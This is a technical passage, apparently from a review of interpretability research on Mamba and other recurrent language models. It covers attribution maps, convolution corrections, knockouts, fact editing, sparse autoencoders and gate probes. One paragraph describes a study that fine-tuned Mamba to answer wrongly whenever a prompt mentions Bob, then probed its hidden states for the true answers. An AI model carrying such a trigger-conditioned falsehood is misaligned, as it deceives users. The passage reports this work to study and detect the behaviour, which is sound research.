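One possible reason for the delay is that it keeps different uses of the convolution separate. At any position, the layer may have to write an earlier pair and also look something up with the current token. If it writes at the value, the current token has to be both the stored value and the query. If it writes one token later, the key comes from two tokens back, the value from one back and the query from the current token, so each uses its own slice. That would fit the three working slices in mamba-370m. But the circuit of Koren and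 colleagues works without this separation by using different channels for storing and querying, and none of these papers tests whether the separation makes training easier.

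## Attribution maps and knockouts for a recurrent state

In a transformer, researchers can read the attention weight for every pair of tokens and set a weight to zero to see whether the model relied on it. Mamba doesn't compute these weights, but they can be derived from its recurrence. Several groups have done this to map which tokens contributed to an output or to cut the link between two tokens. These methods can identify the wrong token because of the shift the convolution introduces. They can also miss a token that caused the layer to discard stored information but added none.

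### The implicit attention matrix

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, collected the coefficients of the unrolled recurrence into a matrix. Leaving out the direct path $Dx_t$, the output of one channel is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s.$$

Row $t$ of the matrix corresponds to the position where the layer reads its state, and column $s$ to the position where it wrote to that state. The layer has been described as a form of attention on this basis, although no softmax acts on the weights, so they can be negative and need not sum to one. Mamba also has far more of these matrices than a transformer does. A small vision model built on Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads.

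Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels to get one map per layer, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. They combine these into one map for the whole model by adding the identity matrix to each layer's map, to account for the residual stream, and multiplying the results. Another version, Mamba-Attribution, weights each layer's map by a gradient so that the result applies to one particular answer.

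In this formula, $x_s$ is the SSM input, which has already passed through the convolution and the nonlinearity, so column $s$ describes a mixture of token $s$ and the few tokens before it. In the one-channel layer from the previous section, a name enters at position 3 and the convolution moves it to position 4. The weights for reading at position 6 are $\alpha_{6,3} = 0.9^3 = 0.729$ and $\alpha_{6,4} = 0.9^2 = 0.81$. Since the SSM input is 0 at position 3 and 1 at position 4, the map assigns the whole output of 0.81 to position 4. A heat map labelled with the prompt words would highlight the word after the name.

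Wang and colleagues' patching results imply the same error in layer 17 of mamba-130m, where the map would show B's contribution in the next token's column.

### Correcting the map for the convolution

If the convolution were the only step before the recurrence, the correction would be exact. Let $f_k$ be the weight that the convolution gives to the token $k$ places back, and $w$ the width of its window, so that $x_j = \sum_{k=0}^{w-1} f_k\, u_{j-k}$. Substituting this into the formula for $y_t$ and collecting the terms for each layer input $u_s$ gives

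$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \Bigl[\, \sum_{k=0}^{\min(w-1,\,t-s)} f_k\, \alpha_{t,s+k} \Bigr]\, u_s.$$

The bracketed term is the corrected weight, which sums the contributions of token $s$ from every column into which the convolution copied it. In the one-channel layer, $f_0 = 0$ and $f_1 = 1$, so the corrected weight of position 3 is $\alpha_{6,4} = 0.81$, which restores the attribution to the name.

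*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) made this correction and added the remaining parts of the layer. Its map is the product $H = W \alpha Z M$, where $M$ is the convolution written as a matrix, $Z$ represents the nonlinearity, and $W$ is the gate that multiplies the output.

The nonlinearity, SiLU, is harder to divide among tokens. It multiplies its input $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. Suppose the current token contributes 2 to $z$ and the previous token contributes −2. Then $z = 0$, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the output is 0. Zimerman and colleagues hold $\sigma(z)$ fixed at 0.5, which credits the tokens with 1 and −1. These credits add up to the correct output, but without the previous token the output would be SiLU(2) = 1.76, not the 1 credited to the current token. When a nonlinearity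 follows the convolution, a map can therefore account exactly for the output of one run and still incorrectly predict the effect of an intervention.

Zimerman and colleagues tested which parts mattered by comparing heat maps from a vision model with the true outlines of objects in photographs. The full map classified 79.6 per cent of pixels correctly. Accuracy fell to 70.0 per cent without the convolution, 75.1 per cent without the output gate and 79.3 per cent without the nonlinearity. This suggests that the convolution matters most, although finding an object's outline is a different task from finding a word. In language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the full map improved one token-removal score by about 2 per cent and another by more than 10 per cent.

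### What fixed coefficients leave out

Even with the correction for the convolution, the maps hold $A$, $B$ and $C$ fixed at their values from one run. But these coefficients depend on the input, so a token can also affect the output by changing them.

In Gu and Dao's simplest case, the state update is $h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$. If the state holds a name with value 1 and the next token is a full stop with an SSM input of 0 and a gate of 0.9, the state drops to 0.1. With a gate of 0, it would have stayed at 1. The attribution map still gives the full stop a score of 0.9 × 0 = 0, because the token added nothing to the state.

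For one channel, the complete effect of a small change in $x_s$ is

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} = \alpha_{t,s} + \sum_{j \le t} \frac{\partial \alpha_{t,j}}{\partial x_s}\, x_j,$$

and the maps keep only the first term. Attention maps for transformers have a similar gap, since they show the weights but not how the queries and keys produced them. The gap is wider in Mamba, because a token's $A_s$ rescales everything the layer stored earlier. A map can therefore show where the content of an answer came from, but it cannot show which token decided that this content would survive.

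### MambaLRP and LaTIM

Two later methods pass credit back through the convolution to the original tokens. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. The total should stay the same at every step. The researchers began with gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the output's gradient with respect to that input, and found three places in a Mamba layer where the total changed.

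The output gate multiplies two factors, $z_A$ and $z_B$. If both depend on the input, gradient × input counts their product twice, so MambaLRP gives each factor half of the credit. At the SiLU activation it holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed, as Zimerman and colleagues do, and in the recurrence it holds $A$, $B$ and $C$ fixed. It then passes credit through the convolution in proportion to each token's contribution.

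Because the gate at position $t$ depends only on token $t$, the halving rule gives that token half of the credit that enters a layer's output at $t$, whatever the prompt. This may partly explain why, when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues asked a model to retrieve a passkey from a long text, the token just before the answer usually came out as the most relevant.

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, divide each layer's output into one vector per input token. In the notation used here, token $s$ contributes

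$$v_{t \leftarrow s} = \sum_{k} \alpha_{t,s+k}\, \mathrm{SiLU}(f_k u_s)$$

to the SSM output at $t$, apart from the direct path. This is the corrected map with the nonlinearity applied to each token's share separately. LaTIM then multiplies the vector by the output gate, projects it to the width of the residual stream and reduces it to a score, for example its length.

The shares do not add up to the true output, because the SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs. For the contributions 2 and −2, the shares add up to 1.76 − 0.24 = 1.52, but the true output is 0. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, the average error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last. Pitorro and Treviso also continued training this model while phasing out the nonlinearity, which made the decomposition exact. Translation quality fell only from 83.4 to 83.3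 on a standard score, but an exact map of the retrained model may not be accurate for the original.

| Method | Convolution | SiLU after the convolution | $A$, $B$, $C$ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention (Ali and colleagues) | Left out | Left out | Fixed | Position and omitted influence |
| Corrected map (Zimerman and colleagues) | Included | Factor held fixed | Fixed | Omitted influence |
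| MambaLRP | Included | Factor held fixed | Fixed | Omitted influence |
| LaTIM | Included | Applied to each share | Fixed | Omitted influence, and shares that do not add up |

### How well the maps perform

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP by deleting input tokens in order of their relevance scores. If the scores are right, the model's output should fall faster when the most relevant tokens are deleted first than when the least relevant are. They measured the area between the two output curves. For Mamba-2.8b fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the area was 1.157 with MambaLRP and 0.007 with random scores. Plain gradient × input gave −0.043, which is no better than chance.

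That failure matters for attribution patching, which uses the same formula with a corrupted value in place of zero. Attribution patching may not fail as badly, because a corrupted prompt may stay closer to the original, where the gradient is more reliable. Still, the result is a reason not to trust raw gradients through a selective recurrence without checking them.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then removed their three rules one at a time. For the smallest model, the score on film reviews was 1.978 with all three rules, 1.943 without the rule for SiLU and 1.721 without the rule for the output gate. It fell furthest, to 0.577, without the rule that holds $A$, $B$ and $C$ fixed, so the map was better when it left out the influence of these coefficients.

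This does not show that the influence is small. Deleting a token removes its effect on the gates as well as its content, so MambaLRP would score worse on this test if it missed an important gate. More likely, a gradient estimates this influence badly. In the earlier example of a memory lasting fifty tokens, the gradient greatly overstated the loss, and a map can be less accurate with such an estimate than without it. Sentiment classification is also an easy case for a method that follows content, since a word like "disgusting" largely determines the answer by itself.

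Pitorro and Treviso compared the methods on two other tasks. In one, small models trained from scratch copied a string of 50 tokens, and a good map should link each copied token to its source. In the other, models translated German into English, and a good map should link each English word to its German counterpart. The table shows average precision for copying, where higher is better, and alignment error rate for translation, where lower is better. The deletion scores come from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' tests of Mamba-2.8b, and the translation scores are for a Mamba-1 model with 370 million parameters.

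| Method | Deletion, film reviews | Copying | Translation, gold alignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, vector length | – | 0.41 | 0.44 |

MambaLRP does well on deletion but poorly on copying. One reason may be that it combines all layers, while Pitorro and Treviso take the other two methods' scores from a single layer. When they made LaTIM combine all layers in the translation task, its error rose to 0.69, higher than MambaLRP's.

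The copying test cannot detect a one-position shift. Pitorro and Treviso counted three diagonals of the map as correct, so a method that credits a neighbouring token can score as well as one that credits the right token. Word alignment is stricter because the neighbouring word is usually wrong. On that test, both methods that include the convolution roughly halve the error of Mamba-Attribution. But they also differ from it in other ways, and neither paper tested the corrected map of Zimerman and colleagues, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from fixing the position. Alignment also measures agreement with human translators, and a model may not retrieve words the way humans pair them.

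In one passkey prompt, the key was 6300, but the text also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". Mamba-2.8b produced the right number, while MambaLRP attributed the final digits to the room number. A test that only checks the answer would miss this, but the map alone does not prove that the model used the room number. Changing the room number and leaving the passkey alone would have settled which one the model used, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not report doing so.

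### Locating and editing facts in Mamba-2.8b

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) used interventions to study facts learnt in training by Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They patched the residual stream at each layer and token for 400 facts. In one example, the clean prompt asked which sport Michael Jordan played professionally, and the corrupted prompt replaced Jordan with Pelé.

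Patching restored the right answer at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. Earlier work had found the same pattern in GPT models. These patches replace the residual stream between layers, so the convolution cannot cause a position error, and they capture all of the token's influence, including its effect on the gates.

It was harder to tell which part of the layer recalls the fact. SSM outputs mattered mainly at the end of the prompt, as attention outputs do in transformers. In Pythia, MLP outputs mattered at the subject but not at the end. No component of Mamba showed that pattern. Sen Sharma and colleagues then restored the clean residual vector at the last subject token while keeping one component at its corrupted values. Up to about layer 27, blocking the SSM output or the gate considerably weakened the effect of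 the restoration, and blocking the layer's whole output weakened it most. Recall at the subject therefore seems to involve both branches of the layer.

They also edited facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). This method slightly changes one weight matrix so that the vector for a subject leads to a different answer, for example that Emmanuel Macron is president of England. They scored 2,000 edits on whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether this held when the prompt was rephrased, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same. Edits worked in a range of early and middle layers, whether they changed the matrix that feeds the convolution, the one that feeds the gate or the one that produces the layer's output. The output matrix gave the best results. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers.

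Edits to three different matrices succeeded across many layers, so a successful edit shows that a fact can be overwritten at that site, but not that the model stored it there. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite the same finding for transformers, where the sites that patching identifies are not always the best ones to edit.

### Why a single link is hard to cut

Patching shows that the subject and the end of the prompt both matter, but it doesn't show when information passes from one to the other. In a transformer, researchers find this out with attention knockout. They set the attention score from a late token $q$ to an early token $k$ to minus infinity, which removes one link and leaves the rest of that layer's attention pattern nearly intact.

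Mamba has no attention score to change, and corrupting token $k$ alters every later state in the layer, so it does not isolate the link from $k$ to $q$. The implicit attention matrix seems to avoid this problem. The recurrence is linear when its coefficients are fixed, so a researcher can calculate $\alpha_{q,k}\,x_k$ and subtract it from the output at $q$ alone.

When Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this, Mamba-2.8b could often still refer to token $k$, both in copying and in factual recall. They attribute this to the convolution. With a window of four, token $k$ also enters the SSM inputs at the next three positions and reaches $q$ through them. Subtracting those contributions as well would require dividing the output of SiLU among the tokens in the window, which has no exact solution. The subtraction therefore has a position error: it removes what the layer wrote at $k$, and part of what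 token $k$ contributed was written later. (Information could also have reached $q$ by way of other tokens and layers.)

They settled for a cruder intervention, replacing the input to the convolution at token $k$ with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, in ten neighbouring layers at once. This acts before the shift, so it has no position error. But it hides token $k$ from all later tokens, not just from $q$. It also changes the coefficients at $k$ and the positions just after it, which affects how much of the earlier text the state retains. These side effects make the intervention too broad, whereas the subtraction was too narrow.

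Across 700 facts, hiding the subject lowered the probability of the right answer most in the first layers, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name, and in layers 43 to 48 of 64, where the SSM seems to carry information about the subject to later tokens. Hiding the other words of the prompt in early and middle layers lowered the probability by up to half. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot show that the final token has a special role, because the tokens in between lose the information too.

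### Mamba Knockout

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, went back to cutting a single link, from position $k$ to position $q$. They computed the implicit attention matrix and set the entry $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero. A Mamba-2 layer can be written equivalently as masked linear attention, which already contains this matrix, so the cut has a direct interpretation there. In both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, the cut removes what the layer wrote at $k$ from the output at $q$ but not from the outputs at other positions.

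They used 672 facts, such as who owns Beats Music, that every model in the main comparison answered correctly. They cut links to the last token in nine neighbouring layers at a time. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba (a 7-billion-parameter model with the Mamba-1 architecture) and GPT-2, cutting the links from the subject lowered the probability of the right answer, most strongly about 70 per cent of the way through the layers. The pattern held across model sizes and in two other transformer families, Llama 3 and Mistral.

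The families differed in their dependence on other tokens.

| Links cut to the last token from | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Drop in late-middle layers | Drop in late-middle layers | Drop in late-middle layers |
| The words that state the relation | Drop in early layers, fading later | Drop in later layers, then a rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise |
| The first token | Clear drop | Little effect | Little effect |
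| The last token itself | Little effect | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect |

Endy and colleagues argue that this simple cut reproduces what attention knockout finds in transformers, despite the difficulty that Sen Sharma and colleagues described. But like the subtraction that failed, it removes the SSM input at $k$ rather than token $k$, so it has the same position error. The paper lists convolution among the token-by-token operations that the method cannot explain. However, the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens, which causes the position error.

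The subject result probably holds despite this error. Most subjects have several tokens, and if the layer writes each one a position late, the columns that the cut removes still include all but the last. The cut would therefore understate the subject's importance. The layers also agree with those of Sen Sharma and colleagues, who intervened before the convolution. Layers 43 to 48 are 67 to 75 per cent of the way through the model.

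The result for relation words is less certain. In "Beats Music is owned by", the token after the subject is "is", which counts as part of the relation. If some layers store "Music" at the position of "is", cutting the links from the relation also removes part of the subject. Some of Mamba's late dependence on relation words, which GPT-2 does not show, could then be dependence on the subject. Endy and colleagues did not test this, but moving the boundary between subject and relation one token to the right would. The same test would apply to Mamba-2, where researchers have not yet measured the shift directly.

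The cut also misses part of token $k$'s influence. Setting $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero leaves $A_k$ in place for every other link, so token $k$ still controls how much of the earlier text the layer retains. A token that matters only because it clears the state would appear to have no effect.

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. When they cut the link in one layer at a time, only the last layer produced the rise. This effect remains unexplained. Blocking a link that carried the answer should lower the answer's probability, so this link may instead have supported competing answers, or the cut may have pushed the layer's activations outside the range seen in training. Without a matched random control, the size of the change is weak evidence of where the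 model stores the fact.

Endy and colleagues also cut links only in selected channels. Cutting the links from the subject in the slowest-decaying third of channels had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. They conclude that the slow channels carry facts between tokens. Much of this result follows from the arithmetic of the recurrence. A channel that keeps half of its state at each step retains about 0.1 per cent of it after ten tokens, so its link to a distant subject is already close to zero before the cut.

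## Probes of gates and states, and what the probed units do

Many interpretability tools read or change what the residual stream holds at one token, rather than tracing a path through the model, and they work on recurrent models with little adjustment. Probes of a recurrent layer's gates and states need more care. In Mamba-2, a gate probe picked out heads that mattered, but other heads mattered as much, and the signal the probe read accounted for little of the effect.

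### Steering, lenses and latent knowledge

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three residual-stream tools on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. For steering, they took the average difference in activations between prompts that did and did not show a behaviour, and added it to the model's activations as it answered. Across seven behaviours, the largest change in probability was 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and 0.2 in BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text. Sycophancy hardly changed in either model. Steering the recurrent state also worked, but combining it with residual-stream steering had less effect than the sum of the two, perhaps because changing the residual stream already alters the state.

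The tuned lens behaved much as it does in transformers, with predictions improving steadily from layer to layer. In Mamba's earliest layers, it returned the input token instead of predicting the next one, because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score candidates for the next token.

In the third test, on latent knowledge, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested whether the probes could recover the right answers to hard questions that mentioned Bob. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Over eleven tasks, a logistic-regression probe averaged 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM-3b.

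These results are good, given that nobody had redesigned the tools. They concern what information a token's residual vector contains. Paulo and colleagues note that they did not test circuit-level tools, which are used to study how that information got there.

### Matching features between Mamba and Pythia

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as a digit or a word ending. SAEs do not depend on a model having particular internal components, so researchers can use them to compare architectures.

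Wang and colleagues, who used patching to find the one-token delay in mamba-130m, also trained SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of that model and of Pythia-160M. Both models were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. For each Pythia feature, the team looked for the Mamba feature whose activations had the highest correlation with it over a million tokens. These highest correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds and 0.81 between two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did.

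Matching features also sat at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers most often had its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no correspondence. The closest matches were mostly simple features that fire on one particular token, which any language model needs, so the average is weaker evidence about complex features.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger result from the middle layers of mamba-130m and Pythia-70m. They recorded the tokens on which each feature fired and compared features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. By their count, 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature.

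That figure depends on a lenient threshold. Nagaraj and colleagues counted features as aligned if their similarity was above 0.35, a cut-off they chose after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. Two features that fire equally often and have a similarity of 0.41 share only 58 per cent of their tokens. Two unrelated features that each fire on 52 per cent of tokens would reach 0.35 by chance. A chance score that high is very unlikely for rare features, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no baseline from random pairs.

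The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, so each Mamba feature had many candidates for a good match. The small Mamba dictionary may also have forced unrelated patterns into one feature. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a Mamba feature that fires on slashes in web addresses, hyphens and foreign capitals, while its Pythia match fires only on line breaks after times in tables. They suspect that Mamba's limited state causes this mixture, but the small dictionary could also cause it. Wang and colleagues used dictionaries of equal size and two baselines, so their study is better evidence that the architectures share features.

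### How matched features can coexist with a shift

The SAEs in both studies read the residual stream between layers, but the one-token delay happens inside a layer. Two layers can receive the same input and add the same output to the stream at every token, yet store a name at different positions.

The earlier one-channel layer stores the name from position 3 one position late. Suppose a second layer writes the name immediately, multiplied by 10/9, and both layers read their state only at position 6.

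| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer input, both layers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State with the delay | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| State without the delay | 1.11 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Layer output, both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

An SAE, a lens or a probe on the residual stream would give the same readings for both layers. Patching the SSM input distinguishes them, because it restores the answer at position 4 in the first layer and at position 3 in the second. Strong feature matching is therefore compatible with the delay, and it does not justify assuming that a position found inside a transformer's attention layer also applies to a Mamba layer.

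### A probe for the state sink

Transformers tend to direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, a pattern researchers call the attention sink. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied a counterpart in Mamba that they call the state sink. The step size $\Delta_t$ gates how strongly a token overwrites the state. In some units it rises sharply on boundary tokens, such as a newline or the marker that opens a text.

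Jiang and Zhang probed channels in Mamba-1 and heads in Mamba-2, because each Mamba-1 channel has its own $\Delta_t$, while all the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one.

For each unit, the probe averaged the raw gate value, before the function that makes it positive, over four classes of token in 30 Wikipedia documents: start markers, newlines, punctuation and words that follow a space. A unit counted as responsive to a class if its average for that class exceeded its average on other tokens by more than 0.5. Units that responded only to start markers were classed as start specialists, and units that responded to exactly two classes as dual units. Start specialists made up 29 per cent of channels in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, but only 5 per cent of heads (254) in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2.

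Different measures of sink behaviour picked out largely different units, even before any intervention. Jiang and Zhang had predicted that at least three of four other measures would pick out similar units, with a Jaccard similarity above 0.4. The similarities were between 0.07 and 0.15, not far above the chance level of about 0.05.

They then removed the specialists' output in every layer and measured how much the model's loss rose. The loss, expressed in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A rise of one nat divides that probability by $e$, about 2.7. A rise of 0.16 nats lowers it by 15 per cent, and a rise of 7.3 nats divides it by nearly 1,500.

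In Mamba-1 the probe was fairly good at identifying channels that affect predictions after the start marker. On the first eight tokens after the marker, removing the specialist channels raised the loss more than removing random sets of the same size, by 3.76 nats in the smallest model and 2.13 nats in the largest. Jiang and Zhang suggest that separate gates allow separate channels to specialise in each kind of boundary, so the channels that respond to the start marker are also the ones that affect predictions there. This did not hold for predicting newlines, where random channels sometimes mattered more than the specialists.

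### Different heads with a similar effect

In Mamba-2, removing the specialist heads also did more damage than removing random ones. To test whether only these heads had this effect, Jiang and Zhang selected the same number of heads by highest gate activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets of 254 heads had only 13 in common. Removing the second set did at least as much damage as removing the first.

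The 13 shared heads might have produced both effects. Jiang and Zhang checked this with a difference-set test. They removed the shared heads alone, then the heads found only by the first probe, then those found only by the second. The table shows how much more the loss rose, in nats, than it did when random sets of the same size were removed.

| Mamba-2 model and tokens scored | All specialists | All top-activation heads | Shared heads | Specialists only | Top-activation only |
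|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, at least one group of unshared heads has a clear effect of its own, so the shared heads are not the whole circuit. The specialists are not the whole circuit either, since in three rows the heads that only the second probe found also matter.

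The heads that matter, however, seem to overlap with both probes' selections, in proportions that change with the model and the task, so the table does not show two complete circuits side by side. Newlines in the larger model are the only case where both sets have an effect without their shared heads. After the start marker in that model, the top-activation set's effect comes from the 13 heads it shares with the specialists. In the smaller model, the specialists without the 11 shared heads do less damage than random heads.

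### Similar heads with different effects

Dual heads responded to both start markers and newlines. They made up 27 per cent of all heads in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 35 per cent in the larger one. Their responses to the two classes were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but randomly chosen heads matched for number and depth reached 0.82 to 0.86. Most of the similarity is therefore common to the model's heads, so it is weak evidence that dual heads handle text boundaries in general or could replace the specialists.

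Removing the two kinds of head had very different effects. For newlines in the larger model, removing the specialists raised the loss by 7.42 nats more than removing random heads, while removing the dual heads raised it by 5.79 nats less. Removing both raised the loss by 9.36 nats, more than the 6.63 nats from adding their separate effects. On a second collection of text, the figures for newlines were 1.57 for the specialists and 0.53 for the dual heads, so the size of the difference depends heavily on the text.

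A trained probe could not have revealed this contrast. Jiang and Zhang fitted a linear classifier to each group's gate values to predict which kind of boundary, if any, came next. Accuracy was above 99 per cent for both groups.

### Changing the gate and removing the output

The probe selects heads by their $\Delta$ gate, but this does not show that the heads act through changes in that gate. Jiang and Zhang tested whether they do by intervening in different places on the same set of specialists. They zeroed the gate's input, replaced it with a median value, or removed the unit's output. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, on the tokens after the start marker.

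| Model | Gate zeroed | Gate at median | Output removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

The gap was even wider for newlines in the largest Mamba-2 model, where either change to the gate moved the loss by 0.16 nats and removing the output raised it by 7.32. Across both models and both kinds of token, changing the gate moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while removing the output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3.

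The first column exaggerates the contrast between the architectures, because zeroing the gate does different things in each. In Mamba-1 it sets the step size to zero. A channel whose step size is zero at every token never writes to its state, so zeroing the gate comes close to removing the channel's output. In Mamba-2 it leaves a learned constant in place, so the head keeps writing with a default step size. The median replacement is milder. Under it, the gate accounts for only 8 and 21 per cent of the output effect in the two Mamba-1 models, compared with 6 and 2 per cent in Mamba-2.

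Still, the test indicates that the Mamba-2 heads do not act through token-by-token changes in $\Delta_t$, the signal used to identify them, because they work almost as well when $\Delta_t$ is replaced with a constant. We don't know which signal they do act through, since removing a head's output removes everything it contributes. The comparison would be fairer if the step size were also set to zero in Mamba-2, so that the heads could not write at all.

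### Pythia, retrieval and shared gates

Jiang and Zhang ran a similar analysis on four Pythia transformers, classing a head as a start specialist if more than a tenth of its attention went to the start marker. Removing these heads raised the loss by 0.6 to 2.2 nats more than removing random heads. Dual heads were rare, at 2 to 12 per cent, and removing them changed the loss by no more than 0.16 nats. The thresholds for attention and for $\Delta$ are not comparable, and Jiang and Zhang report the difference-set test only for Mamba-2. A second probe might therefore find other important units in Pythia or Mamba-1 too.

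A retrieval test gives some reason to expect this in Mamba-1. The models had to retrieve an item hidden in a 1,024-token text, and a trial counted as a success if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats. Both large Mamba models succeeded in all 30 trials, but they failed every trial after Jiang and Zhang removed the start specialists. Removing one random set of the same size caused no failures.

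They also removed the same number of non-specialist units with large overall gate values. Retrieval still worked in Mamba-2, which suggests that the specialists have a particular role in this task. It failed completely in Mamba-1, so although the probe had seemed to identify the causal units there, Mamba-1 also depends on units that the probe leaves out.

Jiang and Zhang suggest that shared gates explain the results in Mamba-2. When all the channels in a head share one gate, the head cannot easily specialise in a single kind of boundary, and the work may spread over overlapping groups of heads. To check whether coarse units alone could produce the pattern, they sorted Mamba-1's channels into random groups of up to 64. The share of start specialists stayed near 29 per cent, well above the 5 per cent in Mamba-2.

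That rules out averaging over channels as the whole explanation, but grouping channels after training cannot show what a model trained with shared gates would learn. The two architectures also differ in head size and state size, and Jiang and Zhang present the shared gate as consistent with their results, not as an established cause. Training two models that differ only in whether their gates are shared would test directly whether sharing gates is the cause. The answer matters for the many current hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet, which also has one decay and one write strength per head.

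### Associations that a model stores but cannot use

A probe can read the state itself as well as the gates that control what enters it. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) probes the state of a model with about 78,000 parameters and a single mLSTM layer, which stores key–value pairs in a matrix much as linear attention does. The model read pairs scattered among noise tokens and had to give the value when a key appeared again. In each training run, accuracy either stayed near chance or rose abruptly to a high level.

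For both kinds of run, Aquino-Michaels fitted a linear decoder to predict a stored pair's value from $k_u^{\top} C_t$, where $k_u$ is the key vector the model had used to store the pair and $C_t$ is the memory matrix at the time of the question. As a control, Aquino-Michaels ran the same decoder with the key of a different pair from the same text.

| Standard models | Model's own accuracy | Decoder, correct key | Decoder, wrong key |
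|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failed runs | about 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| 3 successful runs | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |

A linear decoder could recover about half of the associations from the failed models' memory, but the models themselves could retrieve almost none. The memory therefore held much more than the models' answers would suggest, but the decoder's success did not mean that the models could do the task. Aquino-Michaels concludes that the failed models had not learned to read their memory.

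The decoder received the exact key used for storage, whereas the model has to produce a suitable query from the question. Aquino-Michaels tried to remove this difference by replacing the model's query with the stored key. This lowered accuracy even in successful models, from 93–97 per cent to 19–40 per cent, so the test could not show whether a better query would have made the failed models succeed.

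Decoding also required the key vector from the value's position, where the short convolution had already combined key and value. A researcher who used the key vector from the key's own position would have found nothing and might have reported that the memory was empty.

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) went beyond decoding and replaced what a layer writes. Young trained a sparse autoencoder on the recurrent state of Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, with dictionary entries of the same mathematical form as a single write. Young then replaced the model's own write at a given token with the dictionary entry most active there, and compared the final predictions with the original ones. At 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, this substitution changed the predictions less than deleting the write did. Random entries usually changed the predictions more than deletion did, so the direction of the entry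 matters.

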